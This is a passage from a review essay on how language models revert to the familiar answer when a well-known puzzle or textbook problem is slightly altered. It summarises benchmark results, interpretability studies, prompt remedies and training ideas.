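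But the explanation is easy to fit to almost any result, because nobody has measured the prior odds and the likelihood ratio for these questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could recite the same number of riddles, yet Gemini solved far more of the edited ones. The formula fits this result if the edited words carried more weight in Gemini, but it does not explain why they would. It also treats an answer as a single choice, while in a long response a change can be lost at any of many steps. The formula describes the problem that training rewards a model for solving, and McCoy and colleagues point out that a model may solve it without calculating anything like a prior or a likelihood.

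### The same trade-off in ordinary sentences

Psychologists use a similar formula to explain how people read sentences that make little sense. A reader may take "The cocktail blended the bartender" to mean that the bartender blended the cocktail, because a writing mistake seems more likely than the literal meaning. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) applied this idea to faulty comparisons that people tend to find acceptable. The researchers combined the probability of each sentence the writer might have intended with its edit distance from the written one, which helped predict the strength of the illusion.

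Language models can make the same kind of correction. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) gave ChatGPT sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter", which makes sense if a missing "to" is restored. ChatGPT interpreted these sentences as if the "to" were there 92% of the time. It made the correction less often when it had to remove an extra "to", a slip that people also seem to consider less likely. Its readings therefore depended on the type of slip as well as on which meaning was more plausible.

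Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, tested whether a second task makes this more common. They inserted sums between the words of a sentence and asked models to solve them, then answer a question about the sentence. For GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, the extra task widened the gap in accuracy between plausible and implausible sentences, although o3-mini and o4-mini still answered almost everything correctly. For four other models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, the sums had a similar effect even when the models were told to ignore them. Among the 14 people whose results the researchers kept, the gap grew from 2.5 to 6.4 percentage points.

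These sentences are not famous, so the models were probably relying on general expectations about the world rather than a memorised text. The sentences are therefore an imperfect parallel to a modified riddle, but they show that a model can interpret a sentence correctly in one setting and shift towards a more familiar meaning in another. They also suggest that tests for answer collapse make it more likely, because an edit of one or two words is the easiest kind to explain as a slip.

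### Evidence from inside the models

A direct test of the probabilistic explanation would use pairs of original and modified questions. Researchers would measure how strongly a model's internal activity favoured each answer. They would then alter the part of that activity that came from the edited words or from memory of the original, and check whether the final answer switched. None of the five studies below ran this test, but each is relevant to part of the explanation.

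The closest study is *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), which examined how Qwen 2.5 models retrieve memorised answers to test questions that leaked into their training data. It traced the retrieval mainly to layers 18 to 20, in the middle of the network. Strengthening or weakening particular units there made the model rely more or less on the leaked material. This is causal evidence that a memorised answer can have an identifiable trigger. The next step would be to weaken the same units while the model answers modified versions of those questions. If it then gave the original answer less often, the trigger would be part of the cause of answer collapse.

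In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for a more general switch between reasoning and recall. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The researchers averaged the points for questions that require reasoning and, separately, for questions that require recall, then took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They shifted the points in four small models along this direction or away from it while the models answered.

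Pushing the models towards reasoning raised accuracy on both GSM8K, a public set of school-level word problems, and GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in them. Pushing them away from reasoning lowered accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. The researchers suggest that the models had memorised some of GSM8K and could still recall those answers. However, they measured accuracy and did not count how many wrong answers matched the answers to the original questions. The same method still works when the numbers change, so the test cannot show what happens when an old method stops working.

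A later study, *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026), raises doubts about how much such a direction reveals. It found a direction in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, that separated 200 reasoning questions from 200 factual ones almost perfectly. But a simple program that used only the words of the questions could tell the two types apart with 96% accuracy, so the direction may largely reflect the difference in vocabulary between maths problems and trivia. The direction also shifted considerably in a version of the model with further training in mathematics. Telling an original question from its modified version is a much harder and more relevant test than telling maths from trivia, because the two versions share nearly all their words.

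A solution can be likely to fail well before its first visible mistake, which is a reason to be careful about reading responses line by line. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a program used a model's internal activity during the first written step to predict whether the whole solution would fail. It scored 0.787 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, nearly as well as when it had the entire solution. Some of this may reflect how hard each problem was, and the researchers describe the signal as diagnostic, not causal.

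A model may also retain a condition that has disappeared from its written response. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) transferred internal activity from a model's written reasoning into another run on the same kind of school-level problem. The transferred activity often contained information that helped solve the problem, even when the original response had ended in a wrong answer. In the round-table response, the presenters' order disappears from the text at step 4, but the model may have stopped using it earlier, or may have retained it without using it.

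## How often models revert, and what extended reasoning changes

Published rates of answer collapse differ widely, partly because researchers test different kinds of questions. In *MATH-Perturb*, each model gave the original answer to between 2% and 6% of the hard perturbations. Another team edited famous puzzles to make the answer obvious, and five of eight models repeated the original solution, including its now wrong answer, more than a quarter of the time. Researchers also disagree about whether extended reasoning makes the mistake more or less common.

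### Elementary problems with one changed condition

Yan and colleagues published RoR-Bench in April 2025. It contains 215 pairs of short problems in Chinese, 158 in text and 57 about an image, and most need only primary-school knowledge. Seventeen people collected classic puzzles online and changed a key condition in each. The new version had to look much like the original, have a single reasonable answer and need a completely different approach. The changes are therefore hard perturbations, although some of the new problems are easier to solve than the originals.

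In one pair of problems, two cars leave cities 300 km apart. In the original, they drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h and meet after 300/130, or about 2.3, hours. In the modified version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet. OpenAI's o1 failed the modified version in Chinese and in an English translation. The failure in Chinese is better evidence because the translation has the cars travelling "in the opposite directions", which could also describe cars approaching each other.

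The team ran each text problem five times on every model and had GPT-4o mark the answers. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Extended reasoning | Original | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 86.5% | 22.7% |
| o1 | Yes | 86.1% | 29.9% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 86.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 80.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 80.0% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 77.3% | 26.8% |
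| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes | 81.9% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 73.7% | 21.4% |

The study became known for losses of 60%, which could mean percentage points or a share of the original score. Five of the 25 model configurations lost more than 60 percentage points, and the average loss was 52 points. All 25 lost more than 60% of their original score.

These losses are an upper limit on answer collapse, because Yan and colleagues did not count how many wrong answers matched the original ones. Thirty-two of the modified text problems have no solution, such as finding an odd ball with an inaccurate balance, and a model may invent a solution to these because nearly every question it has seen has one. DeepSeek-R1 got only 3% of them right and o1 got 14%. Without these problems, the two models' scores rise only to about 28% and 34%, so unsolvable questions explain little of the loss. Models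 may also have taken the changes for typing errors, but that doesn't explain most of the loss, since scores still fell by an average of 47 points when the models were told the wording was correct.

The image problems often used famous optical illusions. GPT-4.5 fell from 91% on the originals to 18% on the modified versions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 63% to 38%. The researchers read the responses and found that OpenAI's models were much more likely to name the illusion. Recognising it helped with the original image but seems to have hurt with the modified one.

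### Famous puzzles made trivial

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, edited 97 well-known logic puzzles by hand, changing as little text as possible, so that each could be answered with common sense.

One of the original problems starts with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting removes one chameleon from two of the colours and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two colours either stays the same or changes by 3. For all the chameleons to match, two colours must both reach zero, so their starting numbers must differ by a multiple of 3. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no.

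The trivial version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple one can meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all the chameleons are maroon.

Four people marked the answers. For eight of the ten models, they also counted the wrong answers that were almost identical to the original puzzle's solution. The total numbers of wrong answers in the table are calculated from accuracy on the 97 trivial versions.

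| Model | Original | Trivial | Wrong answers that repeated the original solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | 40 of 80 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 31 of 78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9% | 27.8% | 26 of 70 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0% | 34.0% | 25 of 64 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36 of 60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 14 of 50 |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 22 of 39 |
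| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | Not counted |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 20 of 36 |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | Not counted |

Between 28% and 60% of the errors repeated the original solution, a larger share than for any model in *MATH-Perturb*. When the correct answer is obvious, there are few other ways to get it wrong, and these puzzles are probably more famous than most competition problems. DeepSeek-R1 and o3 often gave only a final answer, so the team could not judge their solutions, but their wrong answers usually matched the answers to the original puzzles.

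The original puzzle can also influence a response that reaches the correct answer. On the trivial chameleon puzzle, o1 used an argument about remainders, found that it did not rule out all the chameleons becoming one colour, and answered yes. It never described the 15 meetings that make the answer obvious. Its reasoning ruled out only one obstacle, so it did not prove the answer.

Malek and colleagues then tested whether resemblance to the original was causing the errors. They had o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite 64 of the trivial puzzles with a new setting but the same logic, then checked the results. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams when they meet. All nine models in this test did better on the rewritten puzzles, with gains ranging from 5 percentage points for o3 to 19 for GPT-4o.

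This is good evidence that the familiar wording caused some of the failures, because the logic was the same and equally easy. The wording does not explain the whole loss, however. On these 64 puzzles, o1 solved 77% of the originals, 50% of the trivial versions and 59% of the rewritten ones. It may still have recognised the structure of some rewritten puzzles, or had other trouble with them. o3 did about as well on the trivial versions (75%) as on the originals (73%).

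### The same model with reasoning on and off

The May 2025 study by Jang and colleagues is the main evidence that extended reasoning can do harm. It uses 80 puzzles built on ten familiar themes and 84 modified competition problems, 34 from the AIME and 50 from MATH-500. For the competition problems, one language model generated 1,100 unusual conditions. Another model removed those that made a problem contradictory or unsolvable or left its answer unchanged, and a person with mathematical expertise reviewed the rest.

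One puzzle modifies the Fibonacci rabbit problem, in which a breeding pair multiplies month by month. In the modified version the pair is "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never changes. A model without extended reasoning got this right. A reasoning model treated the literal meaning as too trivial, assumed the rabbits were only *temporarily* infertile, and calculated the usual growth.

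The most useful comparisons involve models that can run with extended reasoning on or off. The table shows the average share of correct answers over 16 runs of each question.

| Model | Puzzles: off / on | AIME: off / on | MATH-500: off / on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% / 37.2% | 43.4% / 29.6% | 47.1% / 30.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% / 38.0% | 42.7% / 20.8% | 53.5% / 23.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% / 52.8% | 50.7% / 46.7% | 36.0% / 32.0% |
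| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% / 65.6% | 52.2% / 46.1% | 49.8% / 48.0% |

Every model scored lower with reasoning on. The drops were large for both Qwen models and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the puzzles. Claude's drops on the mathematics, and all of Gemini's, were small enough to be due to chance. A comparison between two separate models went the other way, with the reasoning model QwQ-32B solving 38% of the puzzles, compared with 30% for the ordinary model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

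To find out whether the reasoning models had missed the new conditions or had noticed them and carried on regardless, the researchers had a language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each response and judge whether the model being tested had noticed the condition. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B noticed it in 96% of its responses to the puzzles, but only 38% of those responses ended correctly. With reasoning off, it noticed the condition less often, in 84% of responses, but 74% of those ended correctly.

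To measure how far a response drifts into the familiar solution, Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph's embedding with the embeddings of two reference solutions, one to the original problem and one to the modified problem. The score is the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution:

*S* = (1/*p*) × Σ 1[cos(*r*ᵢ, *r*_orig) > cos(*r*ᵢ, *r*_mod)]

*p* is the number of paragraphs, *r*ᵢ is the embedding of paragraph *i*, and the bracket is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. If 12 of 30 paragraphs are closer to the original solution, *S* is 40%. The researchers call *S* the "contamination ratio", but it does not measure whether test questions appeared in the training data.

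Accuracy changed little while the score stayed below about 40%, then fell sharply. In wrong responses from reasoning models, the drift grew as the response went on, while ordinary models showed no consistent trend. This is consistent with a model building on an early wrong assumption. But the score doesn't show what caused the error, because a response that has gone wrong will keep resembling the wrong solution.

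The team described three patterns in the drifting responses. In *interpretation overload*, the model considers several readings of a plain condition and may switch between them partway. In *input distrust*, it decides that the condition is a typo or translation error. In *partial instruction attention*, it follows some instructions, often the last or most prominent, and neglects the rest. The first two depend on the model having room to deliberate, and they can keep it from using a condition it has read correctly.

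Cutting the reasoning short reduced answer collapse but lowered accuracy on the original problems. When Qwen3-32B had to answer after 2,000 tokens, its score on the modified AIME problems rose from 30% to 51%. Its score on the original problems fell from 73% to 29%, because they take much longer to solve.

### When more reasoning helps

The best recent evidence on the other side comes from atmospheric science. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) changed one detail in each of 67 textbook problems so that the usual method gave a specific wrong answer. They stored that answer in advance so they could tell whether a model had followed the old method or made some other mistake. The models wrote short programs to do the calculations.

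In one problem, the air gets 5°C warmer for every 100 km travelled east, and a wind blows at 20 metres per second. The original describes an "east wind", which comes from the east and brings warmer air, so the temperature rises by 0.001°C per second. The modified version changes only that term, to "eastward wind", which blows towards the east and brings cooler air, so the temperature falls at the same rate. Nine model configurations tried the modified version three times each, and 8 of the 27 attempts gave the original answer. These errors may not come from memory of the textbook problem, because people also confuse the two terms.

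The next table shows how often each model failed a modified problem after solving its original. The researchers call this the Trap Gap.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not tested | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 21% | 6% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 21% | 11% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 36% | 29% |

Reasoning lowered the failure rate for every model tested with and without it. The difference was only two or three problems for GPT-5.5 but about ten for DeepSeek-V4-flash. The table counts failures of every kind, so its rates are only an upper limit on the rate of answer collapse.

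However, the 3% figures may make the strongest models look too good. GPT-5.5 itself proposed 62 of the 67 modified problems, and Ran and colleagues kept a problem only if a leading model could solve it. They treat the result for such models as a lower bound. Some changes also remained difficult, with only 42% of attempts across all the models succeeding when the change took a standard approximation outside the range where it works.

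*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* tested eight model families on 20 counterintuitive probability problems and also found that nearly all did better with reasoning on. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 84%. Most of these problems don't test for answer collapse, however, because the original reasoning still applies.

The altered Monty Hall problem in that set is a closer test. Two doors hide sheep and the third hides a car, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, the "golden" one. The host, who cannot tell the sheep apart, opens a door and reveals the ordinary one. This was certain to happen if the contestant first picked the golden sheep, but had only a one-half chance if the contestant picked the car. The contestant cannot have picked the ordinary sheep, since the host has just revealed it behind another door. The contestant is therefore twice as likely to have picked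 the golden sheep as the car, and should stay. Several models recommended switching, but the researchers do not report how many, or whether reasoning made a difference.

Models do not always use the chance to reconsider well. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, a 2026 study, found that models trained on other models' reasoning tended to work through counterfactual arithmetic problems, which change the usual rules, without going back to check. Prompting them to do so, for instance by starting the response with "Okay", improved performance by up to 60%. On factual questions, the models already tended to reason at length, and shorter responses were more accurate.

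The type of question probably explains some of the disagreement. Extended reasoning lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by about 20 points on the puzzles of Jang and colleagues, but by less than 2 on the atmospheric problems of Yan and colleagues. The puzzles include odd conditions, such as the infertile rabbits, that a model can easily mistake for errors. The atmospheric problems look like ordinary textbook exercises and need real calculation, so extra steps are more useful and a model is less likely to treat the question as mistaken.

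Newer models may also reason better. In the 2025 study of trivial puzzles, Malek and colleagues noted that reasoning models generally did best, but most of those models were also newer or stronger in other ways. In the most closely matched pair, the reasoning model did worse. On the 64 puzzles used for the rewriting test, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved 36% of the trivial versions, while Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 53%. Separating the effect of newer training from the effect of the questions would require running one current model on both the odd puzzles and the textbook problems, with reasoning on and off.

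### Scores on Misguided Attention

*Misguided Attention*, a collection of altered puzzles that cpldcpu started in May 2024, gives a rough view of progress. Many of its questions have a clear original answer to check against. For example, the original birthday problem asks for the chance that at least two of 30 people share a birthday, which is about 71%. The altered version asks for the chance that at least two of them do *not* share one, which is practically certain. Another prompt puts a cat that is already dead into Schrödinger's box and asks how likely it is to be alive.

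By January 2025, cpldcpu had reported steady improvement, particularly since o1, and attributed it to reasoning that let models correct their earlier mistakes. In an informal re-run after the release of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scored 30.3%. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 50.1% without extended reasoning, about the same as Kimi K2 scored with it, and Gemini 3 Flash scored highest. Time-outs lowered the scores of some open models by a point or two.

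These scores are only a loose guide to answer collapse. Some prompts have no agreed answer, and others have no solution, such as measuring exactly 20 minutes with two ropes that each burn unevenly for an hour. A model can lose marks on these prompts without repeating anything from the original puzzle.

### When the modified question becomes familiar

A modified question works as a test only while the model is more familiar with the original than with the modified version. *Misguided Attention* has been online for more than two years, often with a note beside the prompt describing the mistake that models make. The puzzles and problems from the three 2025 studies are public too. Newer models may have trained on this material, so a correct answer could also come from memory.

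Using a different test set does not fully rule out that a model has learned from similar puzzles. Altered versions of the Fibonacci rabbits and the Tower of Hanoi appear both in *Misguided Attention* and in the later puzzles of Jang and colleagues, so a model that learned from one set could do better on the other.

New edits of the same original puzzles would show how much publishing the earlier edits has raised models' scores. In the river puzzle, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. In one published edit, the farmer only needs to get the goat across. A new edit could give the farmer a boat that holds all three, so that one trip is enough. If a model answers the published edit correctly but still describes seven crossings for the new one, it has probably learned the published edit without getting better at detecting changes.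 Similar scores on both would suggest a more general improvement.

Ran and colleagues also tested computer-generated variants, which are easier to replace, by giving 346 of their textbook problems five new sets of numbers each. None of the 16 model configurations did significantly worse on these variants, although the test could have missed a loss of about two percentage points. On 12 of the problems, at least two models that could solve the original gave the original answer to a version with new numbers. Some reversion therefore remained on ordinary textbook problems in 2026, but it was too rare to have much effect on overall scores.

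### The newest models

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published rate of answer collapse for the GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 families, with or without extended reasoning. The closest results are for the preceding generation of models. The 3% failure rate for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from specialised calculations, not famous puzzles. Fascendini and colleagues used famous riddles, but tested models only with extended reasoning off. Gemini 3.1 Pro far outscored Claude Opus 4.6 in those tests.

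The 2025 scores are a poor substitute for current ones because scores were changing quickly. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, solved 20% of the trivial puzzles, and o3, released less than a year later, solved 74%. A reliable current figure would need newly edited versions of famous questions, several runs of each with reasoning on and off, and a count of how many wrong answers match the answer to the original question.

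## What makes reversion worse or better: examples, warnings and training

Showing a model the original question and its solution can help it with the modified question or mislead it. Huang and colleagues tested this with one-shot prompts, which include one solved example. They gave each of their 18 models an original problem with its full solution, followed by an edited version to solve.

On the simple perturbations, where the method in the example still works, 17 of the 18 models improved and o1-mini stayed at 95%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 58% to 83%, and GPT-4o's rose from 62% to 77%. On the hard perturbations, 12 models improved, three stayed the same and three got worse. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus gained more than 5 percentage points.

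### Repaired errors and new errors

These small gains hide larger movements in both directions. For the hard perturbations, the researchers counted two kinds of change:

- *Wrong to correct*: the model failed the problem without the example but solved it with the example.
- *Correct to wrong*: the model solved the problem without the example but failed it with the example.

The table gives both counts for the commercial models, out of 279 problems.

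| Model | Errors without example | Wrong to correct | Correct to wrong | Errors with example | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 171 | 57 | 27 | 141 | +10.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 205 | 54 | 35 | 186 | +6.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 183 | 46 | 33 | 170 | +4.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 121 | 38 | 27 | 110 | +3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 169 | 41 | 31 | 159 | +3.6 |
| o1-preview | 77 | 26 | 21 | 72 | +1.8 |
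| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 61 | 20 | 17 | 58 | +1.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92 | 31 | 30 | 91 | +0.4 |
| o1-mini | 60 | 24 | 24 | 60 | 0 |

With the example, these models corrected between 24% and 40% of their errors. New errors made up between 19% and 40% of the errors they made with the example. This second percentage can be high even when the example rarely causes new errors, if the model makes few errors overall. o1-mini had the highest percentage, 40%, but failed only 24 of the 219 problems it had previously solved (11%), while Claude 3 Opus had the lowest, 19%, and failed 35 of the 74 it had solved (47%).

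Some of these changes would have happened without the example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the hard round-table problem in half of its 20 runs, so any two runs have an even chance of giving different results. If the example had no effect, random variation would still repair some errors and introduce about as many new ones, which is the pattern for o1-mini. The difference between the number of repaired errors and the number of new ones is a more reliable measure of the example's effect than either number alone, and it is clearly too large to be chance only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

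Huang and colleagues attribute the new errors to models missing the difference between the example and the question. That is plausible, but they did not publish how many of those errors matched the original answer, so the counts do not directly measure answer collapse.

They checked whether any solved problem would have the same effect, by replacing the original with a random problem from the same branch of mathematics. On the hard perturbations, GPT-4o scored 39% with no example, 37% with a random one and 43% with the original. The original was a better example than the random problem for 14 of the 15 models compared. Its solution evidently contained useful mathematics even where its method no longer worked without changes, as in the round-table problem.

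### Systems that look up solved problems

Many AI products use retrieval, which means searching a library for material related to the user's question and adding it to the prompt. An AI mathematics tutor, for example, might look up solved problems similar to the one a student enters.

If the student's problem is a modified version of one in the library, the search will probably find the original, as Huang and colleagues' search nearly always did. The tutor would then have the original solution in its prompt when it answered, as the models did in the one-shot experiment. This solution will usually help if only a number has changed. If the original method no longer works, the solution will help with some problems and mislead the tutor on others.

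The search measures only how similar the two questions are, so the tutor cannot tell from its results which kind of edit was made. A real library would contain more competing problems than Huang and colleagues' test did, so the original might not always rank first, but the other results could be misleading in the same way.

### Telling the model to read literally

Yan and colleagues added an instruction before their modified Chinese problems to stop models from treating the changes as typing mistakes. They guaranteed that the problems contained no errors and told the model to follow their literal meaning strictly, but did not mention that they had altered them.

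Accuracy on the modified text problems rose by about 5 percentage points on average across the 25 model configurations. The largest gain was 11 points, for o1, while two models did slightly worse. GPT-4o, which marked the answers, also needed similar instructions. Although it was given the answer key, it would dispute the problem instead of the answer it was marking unless it was told not to question the key.

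Making the edit more obvious sometimes works too. One problem asks how long a boat takes to return after travelling downstream for 8 hours. The boat moves at 15 km/h in still water, and the current is 3 km/h. In the original, the boat sails downstream at 18 km/h and covers 144 km, so returning at 12 km/h takes 12 hours. In the modified version, it only drifts downstream and covers 24 km, so returning takes 2 hours. o1 answered 12 hours when the text used "drifting" and also failed with "floating", but it recognised the change when the text used both words.

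This was an informal test, and the same approach failed on the problem about two cars driving apart. Even when the researchers rewrote the problem to state that the car in the east travels east and the car in the west travels west, o1 got it wrong.

### Worked examples of altered questions

A prompt can also include solved problems to show that small changes matter. Yan and colleagues tried this by giving the model either the original version of the problem it was about to solve or other modified problems with their solutions. The table shows the average gain on the modified text problems for nine models.

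| Added to the prompt | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|
| The original problem and its solution | 5.2 |
| The original problem and its solution, plus the instruction to read literally | 12.5 |
| One other modified problem and its solution | 3.8 |
| Five other modified problems and their solutions | 10.3 |

The best result was 49%, which o1 scored when given both the original problem and the instruction. That is 19 points higher than its score with neither, but far below the 86% it scored on the unaltered problems. DeepSeek-R1 gained only about 6 points from the same combination.

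One of the team's examples shows how the original solution can mislead a model. Four people have to cross a river with one swimming ring, which at most two of them can use at a time. They take 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes to cross alone, and a pair moves at the speed of its slower member. In the original, everyone needs the ring, so someone has to keep bringing it back, and the quickest plan takes 17 minutes. In the modified version, only the slowest person can't swim, so that person can use the ring while the others swim, and everyone gets across in 10 minutes without anyone bringing the ring back. In an English translation of this prompt, o1 had the original solution as an example and still had someone bring the ring back.

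The prompts had their largest effect on the problems with no solution. The instruction raised average accuracy on these by 11 points, one example of another unsolvable problem raised it by 14, and the two together raised it by 27. GPT-4.5 went from 13% to 58%, while DeepSeek-R1 went only from 3% to 11%. But an example whose answer is "this has no solution" may just make a model more likely to give that answer. To rule this out, researchers would have to try the same prompt on solvable problems, and the published results cover only unsolvable ones.

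### Forbidding outside knowledge

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote prompts based on the errors they had found in models' reasoning. They instructed the model not to use external knowledge, not to make assumptions about missing information, and to reply in a fixed format without commentary. The first two instructions are meant to stop the model from using the remembered puzzle in its answer.

All five open models did better on the 149 modified puzzles:

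| Model | Standard prompt | Prompt with prohibitions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.7% | 56.4% |
| Phi 4 | 32.2% | 38.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 30.9% | 35.6% |
| InternLM | 26.8% | 36.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1% | 27.5% |

The gains range from 7 puzzles for Llama 3.1 to 15 for InternLM. It is unclear how much of this came from fewer remembered answers, because the team tested the instructions together and the scores combine every kind of error. A fixed format may also have made some correct answers easier to recognise.

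A ban on external knowledge can also make a puzzle unsolvable if a model follows it literally. To solve the puzzle about the three rooms, a model needs to know that lions survive three days without food and that a fire in a fireplace is harmless, and neither fact is in the question. Any benefit from the ban must therefore come from a looser reading, such as giving more weight to the text.

### Anthropic's instruction about classic puzzles

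At least one developer has put a remedy of this kind into a product. A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that a developer places before every conversation. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps on a page titled *System Prompts*, and the prompts for two models include a line about puzzles.

The earlier wording is in prompts for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It told Claude to write out a familiar puzzle's constraints and support each one with a quotation from the user's message, and it gave the reason: "Sometimes Claude can accidentally overlook minor changes to well-known puzzles". The stricter prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, required Claude to quote every constraint or premise of a classic puzzle word for word before proceeding, to confirm that it was not dealing with a new variant. The instruction is missing from the first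 prompts for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which came out in May 2025.

Quoting the premises should help most when the model would otherwise omit the edited condition or replace it with the original one, because the model has to write out the edited words before it starts to reason. It helps less when the model uses an old method that no longer fits, since a model can copy a condition accurately and then ignore it. The instruction applied only in Claude's website and mobile apps, so researchers who used the API, the interface through which other programs send questions to the model, were testing Claude without it.

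Anthropic's page gives no measurements of the line's effect. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes trying it once on Claude Sonnet 4. He used Riley Goodside's version of the surgeon riddle, which introduces "the emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father" and asks how the surgeon can call the boy his son. Claude got it wrong with and without the line.

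Willison posted the transcripts online under the username simonw (2025). With the line, Claude quoted the whole riddle, pointed out that it had been modified, and said the usual answer was the mother. It then suggested that the boy had two fathers, and reached the obvious explanation only after three more messages from Willison. Without the line, Claude also suggested two fathers and referred to a man "who died in the crash", although this version of the riddle mentions no crash. It corrected itself after Willison asked why the surgeon couldn't just be the boy's dad.

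The replies are wrong, but they are not answer collapse, because Claude did not name the mother. The number of follow-up messages does not show the line's effect, because Willison's question in the second conversation gave away the answer. One run of each kind is also too few to show whether the line usually helps. The test does show that a model can quote an edit, identify it as an edit and still look for a trick. Jang and colleagues found much the same on a larger scale with Qwen3-32B, which identified most of the changed conditions but often failed to act on them.

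Advice about prompts also goes out of date. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quoted an Anthropic employee as saying that the company's newest models work better with shorter system prompts and that examples tend to constrain them. The comment was about a coding tool and may not apply to altered puzzles, but it is a reason to repeat the 2025 experiments before relying on them for current models.

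### Training

*Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions* (2025) describes Anthropic as first making a quick fix in the system prompt, then addressing the problem through training when it builds the next model. The removal of the puzzle line in Claude 4 fits this account, though Anthropic's page gives no reason for it. If training was meant to make the line unnecessary, it had not fully succeeded by 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6, with extended reasoning off, solved only about 35% of Fascendini and colleagues' edited riddles.

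Training a model only on modified questions could replace one fixed answer with another. If every surgeon riddle in the new training data has "the father" as its answer, the model may start giving that answer to the original riddle as well. Training on both versions should work better, because the two share nearly all their wording and only the edited words determine which answer is right.

A model that scores higher after such training may have learned only the types of edit it was trained on. To check, researchers could train it on questions with changed numbers and reversed directions, then test it on questions where a condition has been removed. If it improved only on the types of edit used in training, it would not have become better at reading questions in general.

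Huang and colleagues hypothesize that narrow training makes the problem worse, but they did not test this. They reason that an example in the prompt works like a small amount of training, so training on a limited range of problems should hurt performance on hard perturbations. Their one-shot results support this only weakly, because the example raised accuracy on the hard perturbations more often than it lowered it. MetaMath-13B illustrates the danger better, since it lost its advantage on the training portion of MATH after even a simple edit.

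Yan and colleagues are pessimistic about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making its successful attempts at a problem more likely. The model must sometimes succeed for this to work, but given five attempts at each modified text problem, DeepSeek-R1 solved only 35% of the problems at least once, and o1 only 43%.

However, five attempts are too few to justify much pessimism. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem has only a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23), but a 96% chance in 64. A developer can make that many attempts, and what the model learns from problems it sometimes solves might also carry over to the others.

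### False alarms on unaltered questions

A model told to watch for changes may start finding them in unchanged questions. Yan and colleagues measured this by also adding their instruction to the original problems. The published gains from their worked examples and from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' prompts cover only modified questions, and Willison tried Anthropic's line only on a modified riddle.

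On the original text problems, the instruction lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. Gemini 2.0 Pro accounted for half of that drop, falling from 82% to 44%. Its accuracy fell almost as much when the team removed the randomness from its responses, so the fall was not due to chance. Six of the 25 model configurations did slightly better with the instruction.

The researchers found that models often became too strict about wording. In one unaltered problem, a stranger in a library proposes a game in which each player shows one side of a coin. The stranger pays 3 yuan if both coins show heads and 1 yuan if both show tails, and receives 2 yuan otherwise. Asked whether the game is fair, Gemini 2.0 Pro replied that this was impossible to answer because the problem did not define fairness. But the game is unfair, because if the stranger shows heads at random three-eighths of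 the time, the other player loses an average of 1/8 yuan per round whatever they do.

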